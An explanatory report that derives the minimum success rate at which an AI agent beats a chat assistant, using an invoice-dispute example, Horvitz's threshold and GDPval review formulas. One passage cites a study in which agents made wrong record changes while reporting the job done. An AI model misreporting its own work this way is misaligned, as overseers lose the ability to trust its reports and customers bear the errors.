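# When an AI agent is reliable enough to use instead of a chat assistant

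## What is being decided in the choice between a chat assistant and an agent?

A chat assistant is an AI system that answers in conversation while a person carries out the steps of a task. An AI agent plans and takes the steps itself, using software tools to do things like open a file, change a record or send an email. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and the same model can often serve in either role. The choice is therefore mostly about how much of the work a person hands over. An agent can save time and effort, but it may also fail more often than a person working with a chat assistant. Because some failures have serious consequences, switching to an agent is worthwhile only above a minimum success rate.

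The line between the two is less clear than these definitions suggest. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority's research laboratory, found no universally accepted definition of an AI agent, but distinguished agents by their ability to act on and change an environment. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, similarly describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test for its catalogue of 30 products. Among other things, a system had to be able to change things on a computer, choose its own tools and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

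### One disputed invoice, handled three ways

Suppose a customer complains that an invoice charges more than the contract allows. An accountant working by hand reads the complaint, finds the invoice in the billing system and the contract in a document store, and works out the difference in price. The accountant then issues a credit memo, which reduces what the customer owes, and writes to the customer.

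With a chat assistant, the accountant copies the invoice lines and the pricing clause into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The assistant points out the overcharge, proposes an amount and drafts the letter. The accountant reads the answer, perhaps redoes the arithmetic, and then issues the memo in the billing system.

With an agent, the accountant gives a single instruction to resolve the dispute. The agent has access to the billing system. It looks up both documents, calculates the credit, issues the memo, emails the customer and reports that the case is closed.

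Product names are a poor guide to whether an office is buying a chat assistant or an agent. The German business-software company SAP sells its *Dispute Resolution Agent* as an AI agent, but on the definitions above it only advises. It compares invoices with contracts and suggests a credit memo to the accountant. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* page lists a Billing Adjustment Agent that does act, by cancelling and recreating invoices after a dispute. Software can also act without a language model. SAP's *Deploying Intelligent Dispute Case Management* describes ordinary rules that can issue credit memos automatically, within thresholds that the company using them sets beforehand.

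### The terms of the comparison

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) provides definitions and algebra for comparing the second and third ways of working. Its comparison of chat and agent uses simulated data, so it is not evidence about which works better in a real office.

The success rate is the share of tasks completed correctly, averaged over a stated set of tasks. The choice of tasks matters because an agent that handles simple price errors well may do badly on disputes about damaged goods. A task is completed correctly if the accounts are in the right state afterwards. In a flight-booking example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by the AI developer Anthropic, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says it has booked the flight. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) graded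 refunds, insurance claims and similar business tasks in the same way. An attempt at a partial refund passed only if the right order showed the right refund and no unrelated customer or item had changed.

Time cost is the value of the time a task takes. It includes oversight time, which is the time a person spends instructing the AI, watching it and checking its work. An agent that finishes in one minute but needs nine minutes of checking saves no time on a job that would otherwise take ten minutes.

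Friction cost is the burden of switching between applications and being interrupted during a task. Alpay and Alpay calculate it from the number of switches and disruptive notifications, with a weight for each. In the invoice case, every move between the contract, the chat window and the billing system adds to it.

Failure cost is what it costs to repair, compensate for or live with a failed task. If the memo goes to the wrong customer, someone has to find the mistake, reverse the entry and apologise to both customers. Alpay and Alpay include a value for each success when they measure a system's benefit, but leave that value out of their cost comparison. The failure cost therefore has to include anything lost because the dispute stays unresolved, such as a late payment or a customer who leaves. Otherwise, the comparison will understate the cost of failure.

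### Where mistakes get caught

A chat assistant's success rate measures how well the person and the assistant do together. If the assistant misreads the pricing clause and the accountant notices, the customer still gets the right credit, so the error wastes a few minutes but does not count as a failure. The person can also lower the success rate by leaving out a relevant fact or ignoring good advice.

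A model's score on its own can be a very bad estimate of how well people will do when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Some used a chat assistant and the rest used whatever they would normally consult at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Part of the gap arose in the conversations, where users often left out symptoms and the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Users also did not reliably include the models' correct suggestions in their answers. The participants were members of the public using models from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about accountants in 2026.

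A person and an AI system working together can also do better than either alone. In the question-answering teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people and AI systems together got 81.7% right, compared with slightly more than a third for the people alone and about three-quarters for the best AI on the team. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against legal requirements. Students with an assistant that cited passages in the case files were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without one. The citations probably matter, since they let a reader check a recommendation without searching the whole file.

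Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. An agent may post the wrong credit memo to the accounts and email the customer before anyone looks. Its own report may not reveal the error. In about a tenth of the failures that Li and colleagues examined, on average, the agent had successfully made a wrong change to a record, sometimes while reporting that the job was done. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a system which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended.

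That conclusion is too strong for work that is easy to undo. Digital Watch's news report *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of agents in use, which found that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible and only a tiny fraction are irreversible. For example, an accountant can cancel a credit memo more easily than take back an email promising the customer a refund.

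Offices can also restore the check by having the agent prepare the memo and wait for approval. The choice is then between a chat assistant and an agent with a reviewer. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding when a company's agent is fit for use, defines success rate and operating cost for the agent and its human overseers together, under a particular oversight policy. Adding an approval step changes the success rate and takes more of someone's time.

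### Success over repeated runs

Agents do not behave the same way every time, and one that resolves a dispute on Monday may botch the same dispute on Tuesday. Researchers therefore run each test task several times, and they summarise the results in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Pass@1, the success rate defined above, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents, is the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the same agent's chance of succeeding at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

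The invented results below come from five disputes with three runs each.

| Dispute | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | At least one success | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| B | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| C | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| D | pass | fail | pass | yes | no |
| E | fail | pass | fail | yes | no |

Twelve of the fifteen attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 80%. Pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 60%. Cubing the 80% average would have given 51% for pass^3, which is too low because the failures cluster in two disputes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that even for a single task, raising the one-run rate to the power k is valid only if the runs are independent, and often they are not. It is safer to count the successes directly, as *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) did for one agent on 48 analytical tasks. The agent succeeded at least once in three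 runs on 54.2% of the tasks and in all three runs on 31.2%.

Pass@1 is the right figure for the office's decision because each real dispute normally gets one attempt. Pass@k makes agents look more reliable than they are. Brooker (2026) calls it "exponentially forgiving" in a blog post and accepts it only for simple tasks where the results can be judged reliably and no people are involved. A programmer can generate three versions of a function, run the tests and keep the one that passes, but three attempts at a credit memo may leave two wrong memos in the accounts. Comparing pass^k with pass@1 helps show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. An office that knew the agent tended to fail on disputes like D and E could keep those for the accountant.

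### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most published success rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a set method of grading. Even a perfectly accurate score gives only the agent's success rate on the benchmark's tasks. To choose, the office needs to compare that rate with how well its own staff handle its own disputes using a chat assistant. Bean and colleagues found that models' medical exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them.

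A score also gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues object that this treats a harmless formatting error the same as deleting files. The objection is somewhat relevant to invoices, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests behind Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same Princeton research.

The choice also depends on what the attempts cost. *InfraBench* (2026) ran agents three times on each of 12 tasks in running computer infrastructure, and estimated that the 36 attempts cost between $0.82 and $193.93, depending on the model. Fable 5 passed 91.7% of its attempts for $57.82, and Grok 4.5 passed 86.1% for $15.47. Fable 5's two extra successes therefore cost about $21 each, which is worth paying if a failure costs $500 but not if it costs $5. These figures don't measure time saved, and *Resource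 Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, argues that benchmark capability, time savings and value to an organisation each need their own measurement.

### The invoice example in dollars

The numbers in this comparison are invented. With the chat assistant, the accountant resolves 90% of disputes correctly, at 10 minutes and 4 application switches per dispute. The agent resolves 80% correctly, at 3 minutes and 1 switch per dispute, and issues its memos without waiting for approval. A minute costs $1, a switch costs $0.50 and an average failure costs $100.

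| Cost per dispute | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 × $1 = $10.00 | 3 × $1 = $3.00 |
| Friction | 4 × $0.50 = $2.00 | 1 × $0.50 = $0.50 |
| Failures | 10% × $100 = $10.00 | 20% × $100 = $20.00 |
| Total | $22.00 | $23.50 |

The $10 failure cost is an average, because one dispute in ten costs $100 in failures and the rest cost nothing. The agent saves $8.50 in time and friction on every dispute but loses an average of $10 through its extra failures, so the chat assistant is $1.50 cheaper per dispute.

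These totals leave out the software's own fee, as Alpay and Alpay do. The gap is only $1.50, so a fee could widen or reverse it. The totals also count a failure as $100 in both columns, although a mistake that an agent has already acted on could well cost more to fix.

The result depends heavily on the $100 average cost of a failure. If that average were $20, the chat assistant would cost $14.00 per dispute and the agent $7.50, with both success rates unchanged.

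## How is the minimum success rate calculated?

In the invoice example, an agent that resolved 80% of disputes correctly cost $1.50 more per dispute than the chat assistant. The two would have cost the same if the agent had resolved 81.5% correctly. This break-even success rate is called the reliability threshold, written R*. Alpay and Alpay derive the general rule for R* as Proposition 1 of their paper, and it needs no inputs beyond those in the invoice example.

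### From two costs to one threshold

The derivation starts from expected cost, which is the average cost of a task over many tasks. For either way of working:

expected cost = time cost + (1 − R) × mean C_f + friction cost

Here R is the success rate, so 1 − R is the share of tasks that fail, and mean C_f is the average failure cost. Alpay and Alpay prefer the agent when its expected cost is no higher than the chat assistant's:

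time(agent) + (1 − R_agent) × mean C_f + friction(agent) ≤ time(chat) + (1 − R_chat) × mean C_f + friction(chat)

Now move time and friction to the left and failures to the right. The left side becomes the agent's time and friction cost minus the chat assistant's. This is the handling-cost difference, K:

K ≤ (1 − R_chat) × mean C_f − (1 − R_agent) × mean C_f

The 1s on the right cancel:

K ≤ (R_agent − R_chat) × mean C_f

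In words, an agent that costs more to use has to save at least that much in failures. Dividing both sides by mean C_f, which is positive, gives the rule:

R_agent ≥ R*, where R* = R_chat + K / mean C_f

In the invoice example, the agent saves $8.50 per dispute in time and friction, so K is −$8.50. The chat assistant's success rate is 0.90 and the average failure costs $100, so the minimum success rate for the agent is 0.90 − 8.50/100 = 0.815. The agent's rate is 0.80, which is 1.5 percentage points too low. Each percentage point is worth $1 per dispute, so using the agent costs $1.50 more per dispute than using the chat assistant.

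Alpay and Alpay leave out the software's fee, but it can be included in K. If the agent's fee were $1 per dispute higher than the chat assistant's, K would be −$7.50 and the threshold would be 82.5%.

The formula multiplies the failure rate by the average cost of a failure, which is correct only if failures are no more common on tasks where failure is expensive. An agent that handles small price errors well but fails mostly on the largest contracts will cost more than the formula predicts.

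The cancellation also assumes that a failure costs the same with the agent as with the chat assistant. Suppose an agent's failure costs $150, because the wrong memo has already gone out, while a chat assistant's failure still costs $100. The chat assistant's failures cost an average of $10 per dispute, and the agent saves $8.50 in handling, so the agent breaks even when its failures cost an average of $18.50 per dispute. At $150 each, that is a failure rate of 12.3%, which raises the minimum success rate from 81.5% to 87.7%.

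### When the agent can be less reliable

The sign of K determines whether an agent has to be more reliable than the chat assistant. If K is negative, the agent is cheaper to use, so it can be worth using even if it fails somewhat more often. If K is zero, the agent has to be as reliable as the chat assistant, and if K is positive, it has to be more reliable.

Alpay and Alpay point out that the threshold is no higher than the chat assistant's success rate when the agent adds neither time nor friction. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an agent that saved seven minutes but added two application switches would still have a K of −$6.

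K would be positive if, for example, the accountant spent 17 minutes checking each case after the agent's 3 minutes of work. Each dispute would then take 20 minutes instead of the chat assistant's 10, and K would be +$8.50. (Checking would also change the success rate, which this example ignores.) The table gives the threshold for both values of K, with the chat assistant's success rate fixed at 90%.

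| Average failure cost | R* when K = −$8.50 | R* when K = +$8.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | −80% | 260% |
| $20 | 47.5% | 132.5% |
| $50 | 73% | 107% |
| $85 | 80% | 100% |
| $100 | 81.5% | 98.5% |
| $1,000 | 89.2% | 90.9% |

Both columns approach 90% as failures become more expensive, because a few dollars of handling cost matter less by comparison. Higher stakes therefore raise the minimum success rate for an agent that is cheap to use and lower it for one that is expensive to use. An agent bought to save time will usually be in the left-hand column, where the minimum rises with the stakes.

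A threshold above 100% means that no agent can qualify. When a failure costs $50, the chat assistant's failures cost the office an average of $5 per dispute. A perfect agent would save only that $5, but this agent costs an extra $8.50 to use.

A threshold below zero means that every agent qualifies, including one that fails every time. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out the option of ignoring the dispute. If a failure costs only $5, and ignoring the dispute costs the same as failing to resolve it, then doing nothing costs $5. That is less than the $12.50 for the chat assistant or the $8.50 for an agent that always fails. The agent that succeeds 80% of the time costs $4.50, so it is just worth using.

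A negative R* means that doing the task with the chat assistant costs more than leaving it undone. Either the office should stop doing the task that way, or somebody has underestimated the cost of failure, perhaps by leaving out the cost of losing a customer.

### Solving for the failure cost instead

An office may know its success rates and handling times fairly well but have little idea what an average failure costs. If it knows both success rates, it can rearrange the formula to find the failure cost at which the decision changes, which is K / (R_agent − R_chat). For the invoices, this is −8.50 / −0.10, or $85. The agent is the cheaper choice if an average failure costs less than $85, and the accountant may be able to judge whether it does without working out the exact cost of a wrong credit memo.

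*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes the same calculation for comparing work done with and without AI. Its "break-even defect cost" is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. A tool that is slower but makes fewer errors is worth using only if an error takes longer to deal with than the break-even figure.

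If either the agent or the chat assistant is cheaper to use and at least as reliable as the other, it is the better choice no matter how much a failure costs. Lijo does not set a standard failure cost for the remaining cases, because a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. That seems right for agents too. A vendor can publish its agent's success rate, but to publish a minimum success rate, it would have to guess how much mistakes cost its customers.

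### A simulation in which the more reliable agent loses

Alpay and Alpay illustrate their rule with what they call a pilot, a short computer program that generates 200 made-up tasks. No person or agent carried out the tasks, so the comparison includes no measurements.

For each task, the program randomly draws a number for how bad a failure would be, between 0.5 and 1.5 in arbitrary units, with an average of 1. It also draws a chance of success for the chat assistant and another for the agent, from distributions that average 0.60 and 0.80. It then uses those chances to simulate whether each one succeeds. Across all tasks, the chat assistant succeeds about 60% of the time and the agent about 80%.

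The program doesn't simulate time or friction. Alpay and Alpay simply set the agent's extra time at 0.3 and its extra friction at 0.1, and give each a weight of 1. K is therefore +0.4, and:

R* = 0.60 + 0.4/1 = 1.00

The agent fails half as often as the chat assistant, which reduces the average loss from failures from 0.40 to 0.20 per task. But it adds 0.40 in time and friction, so it is 0.20 worse overall. With only 200 random tasks, the chat assistant's simulated success rate will typically be three or four percentage points above or below 60%, and the threshold moves with it. The agent's success rate is still well below the threshold.

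This result comes almost entirely from the assumption that the agent takes more time than the chat assistant. With the same success rates and no difference in time or friction, the threshold would be 0.60, and the agent would easily exceed it. If the agent saved 0.3 in time and 0.1 in friction, the threshold would be 0.20. The pilot's assumption is odd because people usually consider an agent to save time, though it could be correct for an agent that needs a lot of supervision.

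The program also draws failure costs independently of the chances of success, so tasks with high failure costs are no more likely to fail than others. This makes the multiplication in the derivation valid for the program. It may not be valid for real work, where failure costs and the chances of success could be related.

### The missing value of success

The rule leaves out v, the value of completing a task, which Alpay and Alpay include when they measure a system's benefit. This omission would be harmless if every option succeeded equally often, but the rule is meant to compare options with different success rates.

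To put v back, compare net benefit instead of cost:

net benefit = R × v − (1 − R) × C_f − time cost − friction cost

The agent is preferred when its average net benefit is at least as high as the chat assistant's. The same steps as before lead to:

R* = R_chat + K / mean(v + C_f)

The denominator is larger because each extra success both brings in the value of a finished task and avoids the cost of a failure. If v is 1 in the pilot, the threshold falls from 1.00 to 0.60 + 0.4/2 = 0.80. The agent's average success rate is also 0.80, so the result changes from a clear loss to a tie. If v is above 1, the agent is the better choice. The pilot gives no value for v, so it can't show which of these results holds.

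Leaving out v makes the test too hard for agents that cost more to use and too easy for agents that cost less. In the invoice example, the agent costs less (K is negative), so including v raises the threshold. If a correctly resolved dispute were worth $50 on top of the $100 failure cost, R* would be 0.90 − 8.50/150, or 84.3%, instead of 81.5%.

If the $100 already includes everything the office loses because the dispute stays open, adding v would count that loss twice, and 81.5% is the right answer.

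*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task by hand or hand it to an AI system, with separate values for a success and a failure. In the illustrative numbers behind its charts, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so turning a success into a failure leaves the worker 14 worse off. Handing tasks over unchecked turns a net 10% of them from successes into failures, an average loss of 1.4 per task. Handing over a task unchecked is therefore better for the worker than doing it by hand only if the burden of the manual work is greater than 1.4. Counting only the loss from a failure would have put the cutoff at 0.6.

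In their model, whether a handover is worthwhile also depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. The employer in the same example gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and counts the worker's effort at only 30% of its cost to the worker. The employer loses 2.6 per task from the extra failures, so an unchecked handover would benefit the employer only if the manual work cost the worker more than about 8.7. With these settings, that cost never exceeds 5. A worker whose manual cost is 3 would rather hand over the task unchecked than do it by hand, but this would leave the employer worse off. Similarly, in the invoice office, the accountant may save seven minutes while somebody else deals with the angry customer.

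### An older threshold for when software should act

In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derived a minimum probability for automatic action for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to see a calendar or make an appointment, having been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the person first, or do nothing.

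Leave asking aside for the moment. There are four possible outcomes, because the person either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Let p be the probability that the person wants the service. The expected utility of acting is:

p × utility of acting when wanted + (1 − p) × utility of acting when unwanted

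The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

p* = H / (H + B)

H is the harm from acting when the person doesn't want it, and B is the benefit from acting when the person does. Both are measured relative to doing nothing. The program should act when p is above p*.

The utilities in this table are invented, and the row for asking comes into use below.

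| What the program does | Person wants to schedule | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The harm from unwanted action is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the benefit from wanted action is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold is therefore 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. Horvitz notes that the threshold should change with the circumstances. Interrupting someone deep in other work does more harm, so if the table's value for unwanted action fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 57%. Failing to help a user in a hurry is worse, so the threshold should be lower.

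Alpay and Alpay's rule is the same calculation as Horvitz's, with "the person wants the service" replaced by "the agent will get this dispute right" and "do nothing" replaced by "use the chat assistant". In the invoice example, the chat assistant costs an average of $22.00 per dispute, while the agent costs $3.50 when it succeeds and $103.50 when it fails. Compared with the chat assistant, the agent costs $81.50 more when it fails and $18.50 less when it succeeds. Horvitz's formula gives 81.50/(81.50 + 18.50), or 81.5%, the same minimum success rate as before. The formula also accounts for the value of success, since the utility of each outcome has to include everything good or bad about it.

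The two thresholds still deal with different kinds of uncertainty. LookOut had to guess what the person wanted, and Horvitz's calculation takes the value of each action as given once that is known. An agent that guessed wrong could open the right calendar for a user who wanted to be left alone. R is about whether the agent does the job correctly when the instruction is already clear. For example, an agent could issue the wrong credit to a customer who was certainly owed one. LookOut also made a new decision for each email, whereas an office applying Alpay and Alpay's rule to an average success rate makes one decision for a whole class of disputes.

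Software that starts work on its own initiative can misjudge what the user wants, and it can also do the work incorrectly. If an agent is 90% sure that a customer wants a refund and handles 80% of refunds correctly, the chance that a refund is both wanted and handled correctly is 72%, assuming the two are independent. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a fixed cutoff based only on whether the user needs help will not always give the best decision, because the quality of the proposed action and the risk of carrying it out also matter.

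Tang and colleagues also extend the calculation to any number of options, with Horvitz's analysis as one case. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. The choice can change only where two lines cross at a probability between 0 and 1. If R* is above 100% or below zero, the lines for the agent and the chat assistant cross outside this range, so the same option is better at every possible success rate.

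### Asking before acting

If the program can also ask the person first, Horvitz's single threshold becomes two. Asking does less harm than an unwanted action but is slightly worse than doing what the person wanted. With the utilities in the table, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the person wants the action is below about 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 75%, and act if it is above 75%. Users could change the program's default utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

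Alpay and Alpay's rule compares an agent that always goes ahead with a chat assistant that never does. It doesn't cover an office that uses the agent for every dispute but has it stop when it is unsure. In that case, the agent's overall success rate and the time spent overseeing it would both depend on where it stopped.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models. Their agent estimates how much knowing the answer to a question would improve its final decision, on average. It asks the question only if that improvement is worth more than the user's time and effort. Suppose an invoice agent is 70% sure which of two contracts applies, and using the wrong one costs $100. Acting at once has an expected loss of $30, so a question that settles the matter for $2 of the accountant's time is worth asking. At 99% confidence, the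 expected loss is only $1, so the agent should act without asking.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Some alternatives asked a fixed number of questions, and others kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a set level. A fixed confidence level doesn't change with the stakes, so 90% can be higher than necessary for choosing a T-shirt but too low for a diagnosis.

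### What medical thresholds reveal about the inputs

Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers have calculated the probability of tuberculosis above which treatment is better than no treatment. The formula, from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, is the same as Horvitz's, with "has the disease" in place of "wants the service". A diagnostic test corresponds to the question, and is worth doing only when the probability of disease is in a middle range where the result could change the decision.

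The calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis is about a 2–3% chance of disease, because untreated disease is much more dangerous than unnecessary treatment. Yet most doctors say they would not treat below 20–50%, possibly because they put more weight on a death caused by treatment than on one caused by untreated disease. In a small study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, allowing for cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% they gave by intuition.

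A manager might likewise regard a wrong memo from an agent as worse than the same memo from an accountant. There may be good reasons for this, such as the effect on customers' trust. The manager can make that judgment explicit by giving the agent a higher failure cost, which colleagues can then see and question. A manager who demands 99% reliability without stating a failure cost may be assuming one so high that nobody would defend it if it were stated.

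Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the classic medical formula requires the probability of disease and the value of each outcome to be independent. This condition fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a new blood clot, because the event then enters the calculation twice. They recommend a different threshold for such cases. The agent calculation requires a similar independence when it multiplies the failure rate by an average failure cost.

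Even a correct formula can lead to poor decisions if its probabilities are wrong. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that offers help only when the user is likely enough to accept it, with a threshold based on the harm from unwanted offers and from missed opportunities to help. In one experiment, they removed the rest of the system and compared ways of setting the threshold. A plain 50% cutoff caught 92.4% of the moments when users wanted help, compared with 38.5% for a threshold calculated from the two harms and 72.4% for one that also used the estimated need for help. The plain cutoff also had the lowest false-alarm rate. Fu and colleagues attribute its advantage to poorly calibrated estimates of need, meaning that the estimated probabilities did not match how often people needed help.

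The invoice office could make the same kind of error. Its threshold, R*, shifts by one percentage point for every point of change in its estimate of the accountant's success rate with the chat assistant. If the true rate is 85% instead of 90%, R* drops to 76.5%, and the agent that seemed to fall just short is the cheaper choice.

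## What changes when a person checks, retries or redoes the work?

The reliability threshold R* assumes that the agent's work goes out as soon as it is finished. In many offices, a person reviews the work first and redoes whatever is wrong. When the reviewer catches a failure, the office loses some working time instead of a customer, so an agent can be worth using at a much lower success rate. How much lower depends on how long the review takes and how many errors the reviewer misses.

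### Reviewing every draft and redoing the bad ones

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for this way of working. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which involve producing work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared AI drafts with a professional's work without being told which was which.

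In the formula, an expert gets a draft from the AI system, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that are good enough to use. An expert working alone needs the full human time, so the AI system breaks even when:

w = (model time + review time) / human time

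The expert spends time reviewing every draft, but avoids doing the whole job whenever a draft is acceptable. In GDPval, the work took a human 404 minutes on average and the review took 109. If only review time is counted, the expert breaks even when 27% of drafts are acceptable. Including the 4.5 minutes GPT-5 took to write a draft raises that to 28%.

Patwardhan and colleagues set w to the win rate, the share of drafts that graders preferred to the professional's work. A speed above 1 means the expert finishes sooner with the AI system than without it.

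| Model | Win rate | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is well below the 28% break-even rate for time, so using it slows the expert down. The o4-mini model is just above that rate and saves almost no time. The break-even rate for money is about 24%, which is the average cost of a review ($86) divided by the average cost of a job ($361).

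The formula for R* also applies here, with different inputs. The alternative to the AI system is an expert working alone, who is assumed to be always right, and each failure means redoing the whole task once. The difference in handling time, K, is 113.5 − 404 = −290.5 minutes, so R* is 1 − 290.5/404, or 28%.

For an office that already uses a chat assistant, the human time in the formula is the time a job takes with that assistant. A better assistant leaves less to save by replacing it with an agent. If the assistant cut the average job from 404 minutes to 300 with no loss of quality, an agent with a reviewer would need an acceptance rate of 38%.

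### How firm is the 28%?

Several of the formula's assumptions make the break-even rate too high. The 109-minute review time comes from graders who were seeing the task for the first time. A manager who had set the task might need less time, and a 60-minute review would lower the break-even rate to 16%. The true acceptance rate is also probably higher than the win rate, because a draft can lose to a professional's work and still be usable.

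In the formula, the expert also redoes the whole job after a bad draft. If fixing a bad draft took less than 72% of the time needed to do the job from scratch, reviewing GPT-5's drafts would save time even if every one needed fixing. The formula also leaves out review of the professional's own work, which Patwardhan and colleagues note is common. Adding the same 109 minutes of review to every piece of work a person produces would lower the break-even rate to 22%.

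Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell as tasks got longer, so the jobs that an expert had to redo were probably longer than average. The published speeds multiply the average failure rate by the average human time, so they probably overstate the time saved. GPT-5's one-try gain would disappear if the tasks it failed took 476 minutes on average, only 18% more than the overall average.

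Lijo gives a range for GPT-5's one-try speed because the time needed to repair bad drafts is uncertain. The speed is 1.12× if every bad draft needs a full redo and 3.56× if repairs take no time. The upper figure is 404 divided by 113.5, and perfect drafts would not raise it. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. As long as an expert spends 109 minutes on each draft, no improvement in the model can make the whole process four times faster.

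These win rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer results are hard to put into the formula. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the benchmark and ranks models with Elo ratings, as in chess. It rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time, but it doesn't show how often an expert would accept either model's work.

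With GPT-5's drafting time, the formula would give a speed of 1.28× if the acceptance rate rose to 50%, and 2.08× if it rose to 80%.

*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a separate benchmark from GDPval despite the similar name, has more recent pass rates. It tested 20 model configurations on professional workbooks, with five attempts per task. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median configuration passed 19.3%. Only three of the 20 passed more than 28%. If review took the same share of working time as in GDPval, using the best configuration would cut an expert's time by about 10%, and using the median one would add 9%. These estimates are rough at best, because passing a workbook task is a different standard from beating a professional, and reviewing a workbook may take much more or much less time.

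### Trying again after a bad draft

An expert who gets a bad draft can ask for another before giving up. In Patwardhan and colleagues' formula, retrying doesn't change the break-even rate.

To see why, write A for the model time plus the review time, and H for the human time. Every attempt costs A and has a chance w of saving H. The average net cost of an attempt is therefore A − wH. With up to n attempts, the expected time is:

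H + (expected number of attempts) × (A − wH)

Each attempt saves time on average if A − wH is negative and loses time if it is positive, so more attempts increase the saving or the loss. The break-even point is w = A/H, however many attempts the expert allows. With no limit on attempts, the expected number is 1/w and the expected time is A/w. The last column of the GDPval table matches this unlimited case. Repeated tries raise the speedup from GPT-5 from 1.12× to 1.39× but cut GPT-4o's from 0.87× to 0.46×.

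This result holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later attempts to do better, because the expert can adjust the instructions and will review faster the second time. But a failed first attempt is also a sign that the model may be unable to do the task.

Suppose GPT-5's 39% average came from succeeding 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The first attempt would still be worthwhile. But after one failure, the chance that the task was one GPT-5 could do would fall to 18%, and a second attempt would have only a 14% chance of success. That is half the break-even rate, so the expert should stop after one try.

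### Counting the cost of a correct answer

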